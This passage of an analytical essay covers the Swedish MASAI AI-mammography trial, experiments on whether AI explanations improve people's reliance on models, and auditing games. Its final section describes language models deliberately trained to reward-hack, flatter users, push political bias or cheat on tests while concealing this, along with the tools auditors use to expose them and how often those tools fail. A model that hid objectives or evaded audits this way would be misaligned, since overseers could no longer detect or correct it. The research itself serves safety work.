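5. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, the radiologist has instructions to recall the woman unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

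The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group they would read for, so they knew the group, but the women did not.

### Results through 2026

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. The last three rows below come from the final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening.

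| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the AI group, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and nearly the same number of false alarms. This is strong evidence for the performance claim, and for the employment claim in this setting, because it comes from radiologists doing their ordinary work on real patients.

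The result for interval cancers is weaker. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group, so the trial narrowly met its main goal. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported a 12% reduction, but also quoted Gommers as saying that the trial was not powered to show superiority, meaning it was too small to do so reliably.

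The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, so sensitivity was 80.5% (338/420) and 73.8% (262/355) respectively. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later as interval cancers. Chance aside, the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening or later, or would never have caused illness.

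Finding cancers that don't need treatment is harmful because the women are treated anyway. The findings of Hernström and colleagues are somewhat reassuring. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancers (those that have not spread into the surrounding tissue). It would take many more years to find out whether the women live longer.

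### What the radiologists saw of the system's reasoning

The radiologists saw the risk score, and for about 30% of examinations they could also see circles around suspicious places, each with its own score from 1 to 98. Nothing on the screen explained why a place was suspicious or why an examination scored 3 instead of 8. In the terms used for aviation, the trial provided a little operational explainability and no other kind.

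The radiologists saw the overall score before they began reading, so a low score could have made them less careful. The trial doesn't rule this out, but if it happened, the effect was small enough, or the benefits elsewhere were large enough, to keep interval cancers within the accepted limit.

The trial also doesn't show why this system helped where the older software had failed. The model may be better, and the procedure also avoided two known problems with CAD. Most examinations had no marks to dismiss, and the radiologists had to examine the images themselves before they saw any marks. The trial tested the model and the procedure together, so a hospital that shows the marks from the start can't be sure of the same result.

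### Other live evidence

MASAI was still the only randomised trial of AI in mammography screening with published results when its final report appeared, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. That headline misstates the interval-cancer result. Other studies have followed real screening without random assignment.

The largest study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 463,094 women at 12 sites in Germany. Two radiologists read each examination, and radiologists chose whether to use the AI system. The system labelled many examinations as normal and showed an alert if a radiologist was about to clear an examination it rated highly suspicious. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and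 recalled slightly fewer women. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Because radiologists chose when to use the system, the two groups of examinations may have differed in ways the statistical adjustment missed.

In South Korea, Chang and colleagues (2025) had radiologists record a decision without AI and then a second one with it, for 24,543 women. The radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, and the recall rate hardly changed. This design compares each radiologist's decisions with and without AI on the same women, but early studies of computer-aided detection used it too, and a radiologist who knows that help is coming may take less care over the first decision.

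All three studies reached broadly the same conclusion, in countries with different software and ways of working, so the Swedish result is unlikely to have been due to chance or to one unusually good group of radiologists.

### The case for judging by outcomes alone

If a trial can show all this, a hospital may reasonably ask what it would gain from seeing inside the model. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), argues that medicine has never required doctors to understand how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Because theories about mechanisms have often been wrong, London prefers careful tests of accuracy and reliability to explanations.

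The history of computer-aided detection (CAD) supports him. People could easily understand how marks on a mammogram should help a tired radiologist, and Americans spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on CAD. Only data from practice showed that it didn't work.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes a more general claim. He argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust in a model, whereas being able to run the model at will is both. In his account, a user first specifies a "contract", which states the tasks the model should do, the kind of data it will meet and what counts as success. The user then gathers evidence B about the model's behaviour. The model's trustworthiness is the probability

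P(the model fulfils the contract | B).

A user with plenty of data like those in the contract can test the model by running it and counting errors. Otherwise, the user has to rely on less direct evidence, such as tests on other data or mathematical proofs. Shen accepts that interpretability can help when data are scarce or the contract is vague. He also warns that an explanation creates a new problem of trust, since someone has to check whether it is right.

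If trust includes Tate's employment claim, CAD is a counterexample to the view that running a model is sufficient evidence for trusting it. A hospital could have run CAD on a million stored mammograms and learned precisely how often it marked a cancer. That would not have shown what radiologists would do with the marks. Shen could accept this, since he limits his main argument to the model's own behaviour, but a hospital needs evidence about both the model's behaviour and how radiologists respond to it.

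Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, focuses on the people who operate AI systems, mainly military ones. He compares an opaque system to a combat dog, whose handler can't inspect its reasoning but learns through long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood wants operators to be "handlers" in this sense and considers familiarity more important than transparency.

This is a weaker argument against visibility than it seems. Wood wants handlers to take part in the system's training, know what data it learned from, try to make it fail, and help with repairs after a mission. A radiologist who did all that would have far more access to data and development records than the radiologists in MASAI had. Wood also says that explanations could either help an experienced handler or give them a false sense of security, and that only experiments with real teams can show which.

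He reports no such experiments, and the evidence from mammography gives little support for relying on familiarity gained through use alone. Radiologists with more than a year of CAD experience did no better with it. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the readers' only experience of the system was ten correct suggestions in a row, and they then followed many of the incorrect suggestions that came later. Neither study tested anything like the training Wood proposes.

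### What a trial leaves open

The usual reply to these arguments is that a trial covers only one version, population and workflow. This was true of MASAI, which used one version of one program and X-ray machines from one manufacturer. Its 16 radiologists read all the images at a single hospital unit. The researchers did not record the women's race or ethnicity.

An AI program's recall rate can depend on its threshold and on the X-ray equipment's software. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, ran a commercial program on three years of mammograms from a regional UK service. At its preset threshold, the program would have recalled 48% of the women, while the service had recalled 5%. Adjusting the threshold to the site reduced the program's recall rate to 13%. The rate also roughly tripled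 after a software upgrade to the X-ray equipment, although nobody had changed the AI program.

The trial could easily have missed a rare failure. Suppose a fault hides one cancer for every 100,000 women. The AI group of 53,043 women would then have a 59% chance of containing no such case. If one did occur, it would look like any other interval cancer, so nobody would have a reason to connect it with the fault. The trial was also too small to estimate sensitivity in small groups of patients. A subgroup that makes up 1% of all women would have contributed only about 530 women and four cancers to the AI group. None of this shows that Transpara has such a fault. The only easily visible failure in the trial's published record was that the software did not process 342 examinations, which was harmless because those women got standard double reading.

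London's comparison with drugs is weakest on updates. Aspirin is still the same molecule that was tested in trials, but a software company can replace a model at any time. MASAI recruited its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026, so a hospital that buys the product now may well get a different version. The trial used only version 1.7.0, so it provides no evidence about how a new version would differ. A new version could have learned a shortcut that the old one lacked.

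A trial also has to expose patients to a dangerous pattern to discover it. Doctors caught the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma by reading the model, before anyone used it to send patients home. This is an advantage of visibility, but nobody can read an image network in this way.

These objections show that a hospital needs more evidence than one trial, but not that the extra evidence must come from a model's internals. De Vries and colleagues found the problems at the UK service by running the program on stored images, which is black-box testing. Development records would help a hospital decide which tests to repeat, since they should show what the company changed. Before radiologists use each new version, the hospital could run it on its own past mammograms, for which it already knows the outcomes. This would reveal a jump in the recall rate within days. The hospital would still have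 to monitor radiologists at work or take part in another trial to learn how they respond to the new scores.

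## Experiments on whether explanations help people use a model correctly

The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial worked well with a system that gave almost no reasons for its scores. To test whether reasons would help people like them, researchers can give one group a model's advice, give another group the same advice with an explanation, and compare the groups' decisions. Such experiments bear directly on Tate's employment claim and on his view that an explanation is useful if it improves appropriate reliance.

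### Measuring appropriate reliance

A person's response to a model's advice falls into one of four cells.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Rejecting advice here means setting it aside and deciding the case alone, which sometimes leads back to the same answer.

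Suppose three groups work with a model that is right on 80 of 100 cases, and people who reject its advice get the case right half the time.

| Group | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Cases in which it accepts | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 70% | 86 | 79 |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 90% | 94 | 79 |
| Informative explanation | 95% | 40% | 84 | 84 |

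The group without an explanation gets 72 cases right by accepting right advice. It gets another 4 from the 8 cases in which it rejects right advice, and 3 from the 6 in which it rejects wrong advice. In general, if a is the share of right advice that people accept and b the share of wrong advice, then

correct decisions = 80a + ½ · 80(1 − a) + ½ · 20(1 − b) = 50 + 40a − 10b.

People who can't tell right advice from wrong accept both equally often, so a = b and the total is 50 + 30a. That is at most 80, which the model achieves alone. To do better than the model, people have to accept its right advice more often than its wrong advice.

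The acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of success. The persuasive explanation raised acceptance from 86 to 94 cases with no net improvement in decisions, and the group with the best results accepted the least advice.

People's ratings of their trust in a model are a poor measure of whether an explanation helps them use it correctly. A good explanation of a bad model should lower trust, and people's ratings often don't match what they do. Yet most studies of explanations ask for these ratings and count a rise as success, according to *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022). Miller recommends that researchers vary the model's quality and give participants something to lose and a real choice about whether to rely on the model. In one design he recommends, participants get to know two models, one deliberately made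 worse, and then choose which will do each new task before they see its answer. If an explanation works, they choose the better model more often.

### Explanations and team performance

In many early experiments where explanations seemed to improve decisions, the models were much more accurate than the people, as *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) pointed out. When the model is much more accurate, anything that persuades people to follow it looks like an improvement. In one of these experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with an accuracy of 51% alone and 75% with the model's help, but the model alone reached 87%.

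Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the model were about equally good. Crowd workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. About 100 people worked in each condition and earned a bonus for accuracy.

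Everyone who had the model's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words chosen by LIME or one of the researchers. For LSAT questions, it was a short argument adapted from a test-preparation book or written by the researchers in the same style.

On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate when they saw the model's recommendation and confidence, which was also better than the model alone. With an added explanation of the recommended answer, they were 88% accurate. The explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

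The totals combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much like the persuasive explanation in the example. On book reviews, people did somewhat better with the explanation even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to be wary of it.

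They also tried adaptive explanations, which gave arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Doubting the advice helps only if the person can then solve the problem themselves. The factor of one half in the formula above represents that ability.

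### Clinicians who saw a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether image-based explanations would keep clinicians from being misled by a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 received explanations and 231 did not. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician judged two cases without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's prediction.

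*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions and explanations. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased model's predictions, and the paper reports that explanations did not mitigate this harm.

The 4.4 points measure the benefit of the prediction and the explanation together. An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons measured them separately. The neurosurgeons first read 25 brain scans unaided, with 82.5% accuracy. Their accuracy rose to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they saw a saliency map as well. Only the first increase was significant. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes this experiment and rates it as one of only eight studies, out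 of about 50, with a low risk of bias.

The laboratory effect could have influenced both experiments. But the Jabbour study tested explanations where they should help most, with trained users and a model whose faults were systematic, and found that the explanations did not protect users from those faults.

### Combining 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with a model did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

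Neither providing an explanation nor showing the model's confidence made a significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and models divide the work. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output.

It mattered much more who was better at the task. Where people were better than the model, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the model was better, adding a person made the results worse than the model's own (g = −0.54). One research team had used the same design for several tasks, with these accuracies:

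| Task | People alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when a model's advice is wrong. If so, human oversight helps least where the model most outperforms its overseers, and to help there, an explanation would have to give them knowledge they lack.

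The results varied enormously between experiments, so an average effect near zero doesn't show that every explanation is useless. Explanations that help on some tasks and harm on others would also produce an average near zero.

### Where explanations have helped

Explanations are more likely to help when they make a model's advice easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with a model's help. A route drawn through a difficult maze takes much less effort to check than to find, and people who saw one accepted wrong advice less often. Explanations did little to reduce over-reliance when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow, because they then saved people little effort. Fok and Weld (2024), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer, and that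 most explanations don't.

This fits the other results fairly well. Highlighting the positive words in a beer review doesn't help a reader check whether the reviewer liked the beer, because the reader still has to weigh those words against the rest of the review. Similarly, a saliency map doesn't show whether a patient has pneumonia.

Another remedy is to make people think before they accept the advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) places this among the methods that get users to consider the evidence themselves, whereas explanations try to improve their understanding of the system. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it by making people decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. These requirements reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked them less. In the Swedish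 screening trial, radiologists similarly read the images before they switched on the marks.

Much of the research followed a programme on explainable AI that DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, announced in August 2016. In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, Davis, Sealy and colleagues (2020) credit the announcement with popularising the phrase "appropriate trust". In a retrospective on the programme, Gunning and colleagues (2021) reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. They also reported that the effort of interpreting an explanation could hinder users. Users' preference for explanations is therefore poor evidence that explanations improve their decisions.

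Davis and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations helped under such conditions. People identified tree species from a picture of a single leaf, which few could have done unaided. When they saw only the model's answer, they did about as well as the model, which suggests that they followed it. When they also saw an explanation, they did better than the model.

Other favourable results depend on which cases the researchers chose. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the advice was correct, so over-reliance could not appear, and an explanation that made people accept everything would have led them to the right answer every time. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, and some of the model's predictions were wrong. Explanations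 seemed to raise the clinicians' confidence after right predictions and lower it after wrong ones, which is the desired pattern, but the results were too uncertain to confirm it.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent justification for any answer, right or wrong, and the justification doesn't necessarily describe how the model produced the answer. This could make over-reliance worse, but a written argument may also be easier to check than a heat map. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide some support for both possibilities.

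Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict from a short profile whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

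In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that participants could hardly solve alone. High school graduates judged answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers, half of them wrong, came from a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each group of 25 participants saw a different kind of explanation.

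| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the intermediate steps | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full intermediate steps | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and intermediate steps both create false trust, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. People accepted more wrong answers when shown a one-sided argument. When shown the full intermediate steps, they accepted wrong answers at the same rate and accepted many more right ones. With summaries, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though the changes were smaller than with two-sided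 arguments.

The experiment is also too small to rank the methods, because each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is roughly one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. Two-sided arguments are promising but need a larger trial.

The participants' own ratings were misleading. In 83% of responses, people said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written it after the AI answered. They said the same of the actual intermediate steps in only 56.5% of responses. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues (2024), in which people who saw a single response trusted it equally whether its explanation was genuine or unfaithful.

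The most favourable result comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Eighty students answered LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of the ten questions. Those who saw only the recommended answer agreed with 62.5% of the right advice and found the correct answer 27.5% of the time when the advice was wrong. With explanations written by the model, these figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy was 48.5% without explanations and 72.5% with them, compared with 60% for the model alone.

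This pattern matches the informative explanation in the worked example. It is surprising because explanations had not improved results on LSAT questions in Bansal and colleagues' study. Cohen and colleagues gave that study's human-written explanations to another group, which reached only 55.5%. One possible reason for the difference is that the language model's text set out the steps of the argument, so readers could compare them with the question and notice a bad step.

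The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing picture in a grid. In one experiment, 27 students answered three times. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the model's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Only the explanation raised their confidence. In a second experiment, people who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the model's mistakes. This was the lowest rate of any group, but the differences between groups were not significant.

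A description in words is hard to check against a pattern of shapes, so both results are consistent with the idea that what matters is how easily people can check an explanation. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzle and LSAT experiments differed in their models and explanations as well as their tasks. Each LSAT group had only 20 students. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for the correction of mistakes, so one of the two is probably wrong. The LSAT result is large enough to be worth repeating, but it is too early to rely on it.

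According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that people relied less on wrong answers when they were shown sources or when the explanation had visible inconsistencies. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested several interventions that reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also rejected more good advice.

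A newer meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), partly contradicts the older one. It used AI agents to search the literature on generative AI and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002).

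That association doesn't show that explanations improve discrimination. If the model is better than the people, an explanation that just persuades them to follow the model will also increase their gain over working alone. The early experiments had the same flaw. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. The newer evidence therefore doesn't change the general conclusion, with one strong exception that involved written arguments about written problems.

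### Separate tests for developers and operators

The image-based explanations that failed to protect clinicians are broadly similar to the saliency maps that gave the COVID-19 auditors useful leads. The auditors could check a suspicious highlight by editing the X-ray, but a clinician diagnosing a patient can't, and needs to know whether this particular prediction is wrong. It makes sense for the same reason that EASA separates explanations for engineers from those for pilots. The contrast between auditors and clinicians comes from comparing separate studies, since no experiment described here gave both groups the same explanation.

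Davis and colleagues propose a different test for each use of an explanation. To test an explanation for developers, researchers collect a model's mistakes and establish the cause of each, such as an obscured object or too few training examples. They then measure how often developers identify the cause with and without the explanation. For operators, the essential comparison is between people given only the model's output and people given the output and the explanation. Results for people alone and for the model alone show whether combining the two is worthwhile.

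An explanation can support the performance claim or the employment claim without supporting both. If a map shows a developer that the model relies on a hospital tag, and the developer then removes that shortcut, the map supports the performance claim. It provides no evidence for the employment claim until operators have used it and made better decisions.

The operators' test has to include wrong advice, which an accurate model rarely gives. To estimate how often people accept wrong advice to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 100 independent responses to it. With a model that is right 99% of the time, that takes about 10,000 cases. Experimenters avoid this by selecting cases on which the model fails. The share of wrong advice was 16% in the review tasks of Bansal and colleagues, 40% in the LSAT experiment of Cohen and colleagues, and 50% in that of Palod and colleagues. People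 who see a mistake in half the cases probably check more carefully than they would at work, so such experiments may underestimate how much people over-rely on a model that is nearly always right.

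## Language models trained with a hidden objective: what auditors found with different access

When an audit finds no problem, the auditors may have missed one, or there may have been none to find. To measure how well auditors work, researchers therefore need models with known problems, just as the experiments on explanations needed cases in which the researchers knew that the model was wrong. In auditing games, researchers train a language model to pursue an objective that nobody would want and not to reveal it, then give the model to auditors who don't know what the objective is. The games test evidence for Tate's avoidance claim, since such a model can do undesirable things even for people who use it correctly.

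### A model trained to please a flawed grader

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. To turn one into an assistant, developers often use a reward model, a second network that learns from people's preferences to score answers. They then train the assistant to give answers that score highly. If the reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, the assistant can learn to produce them, which engineers call reward hacking.

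In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deliberately trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the reward model that scored it. They also used adversarial training to make the model resist attempts to expose this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026).

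The game showed that people can find a concealed objective, but it is weak evidence about which kind of access they need. Auditors could use the training data, the model's behaviour and its weights, and four teams are too few to separate the value of the weights from that of the data. A fair comparison needs teams with both, teams with only the weights, teams with only the data, and teams with neither. Four teams would allow only one per combination, so a team's failure could be due to its access or its members' skill. Even if the only team to fail is also the only one without some kind of access, that match would occur by chance one time in four. Researchers would need about 20 teams with a kind of access and 20 without it to reliably detect that it raises the success rate from 40% to 80%. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) calls it nearly impossible to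 recruit enough experts for such a comparison. A team also cannot play the same game twice, because it would already know the answer.

### Searching data, probing behaviour, reading activations

Auditors who have the training data can search it by meaning. Semantic search converts each document into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. It then ranks the documents by their similarity to a query, so a search for "ways to get a higher score" can find a passage that never uses those words. This works especially well if the trainers implanted the objective with documents that describe it, a technique that Sheshadri and colleagues adapted from Marks and colleagues, because the search may find a plain description of the objective. But the data show only what the model could have learned, so auditors still have to check its behaviour.

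Behavioural probing requires only the ability to run the model. A model trained not to confess will usually deny having a hidden objective when an auditor asks directly, so auditors change the form of the conversation. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. In user persona sampling, which Marks and colleagues introduced, the model writes the user's next message. The model was trained to conceal its objective when writing as the assistant, and that training may not carry over to the user's role. In text completion, the auditor removes the division into user and assistant and has the model continue a piece of plain text. With all three methods, the auditor looks for slips, such as a generated user message that mentions the trigger for the hidden behaviour.

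A sparse autoencoder requires access to the activations. It addresses the problem that a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a list of active units hard to interpret. The autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a vector of activations x as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. (A feature in this sense is different from the input variables that Shapley values score.) With dᵢ as the direction of feature i and fᵢ as its strength,

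fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ), x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

In the standard form, training adjusts w, b, c and d to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

over many activations. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many or strong features, and λ sets the balance. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

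Suppose x = (3, 4), c is zero, and the available directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃ reproduce x exactly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second, which uses only one feature. To name d₃, a researcher or another language model reads the texts on which it is most active. If those texts are mostly about bottled water, the reader labels d₃ "bottled water".

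A real activation has thousands of numbers and many active features, so the auditor also needs a way to pick out the interesting features. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) scored each feature by multiplying its average strength in the prompt by log(1/d), where d is the share of all text on which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, a feature of strength 4 that is active on half of all tokens scores 2.8. A feature of strength 1 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores 9.2, so the auditor sees it first.

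### Replaying the game with AI auditors

Because software can play the same game repeatedly from the same starting point, Anthropic gave the model from the human game to an AI agent. The agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it used those tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking the model ordinary questions.

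A single agent solved the game in 13% of attempts, and often fixated on its first hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. This is better evidence for the value of each method than four human teams could provide, but it comes from one model with one objective. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game, so its success rate may be unrepresentative. Because the agent sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways that a person wouldn't, the tools that helped it may not be the ones that help people most.

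### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on a much larger scale. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, one subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and one gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

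The researchers implanted each of fourteen behaviours in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the assistant had shown it. The researchers then used two methods to train models of each kind to hide the behaviour, producing 56 models in total. The milder method trained the model to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the stricter one also penalised confessions. In a summary for Anthropic's blog, Sheshadri and colleagues report that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before they were trained to hide the behaviour and about 2% after the stricter method. For models trained on demonstrations, the figures were about 9% and 1%.

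The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it named ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if one was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set-up 16 times on every model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
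| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model that writes many prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

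Steering means adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. Here, the vector was calculated from the difference between honest and dishonest answers. The other white-box tools were a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which converts activations halfway through the network into predicted words) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations).

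After the milder concealment training, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models but made almost no difference on models trained with demonstrations. After the stricter training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with the tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group of models. These results weaken the case for internal access, at least for finding unknown behaviours with current tools.

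Sparse autoencoders helped with some models. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs using activation oracles and 15 using prefilling with a helper.

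Information from a tool didn't always lead the agents to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Steering models towards honesty hurt the audits because the steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agents pursued these false leads. Clinicians in the experiments made a similar mistake when given a biased model's advice.

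The helper model accounts for much of the black-box advantage. Without the helper, agents never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A more capable auditor, or more work on the white-box tools, could therefore change the ranking. The scoring also doesn't count false alarms. An agent that must name ten behaviours will name ten even when the model is harmless, and somebody has to check them.

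These success rates give a rough idea of how much a clean audit should reassure anyone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this sort, and a reviewer can check the ten guesses and correctly dismiss the wrong ones. If an audit with the best tool finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%.

Agents did worst on the models trained on demonstrations with the stricter concealment, finding 22.2% of behaviours on average across the tools. At that rate, a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour from 10% to about 8%, which is hardly enough to support an avoidance claim.

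### Secrets and false explanations

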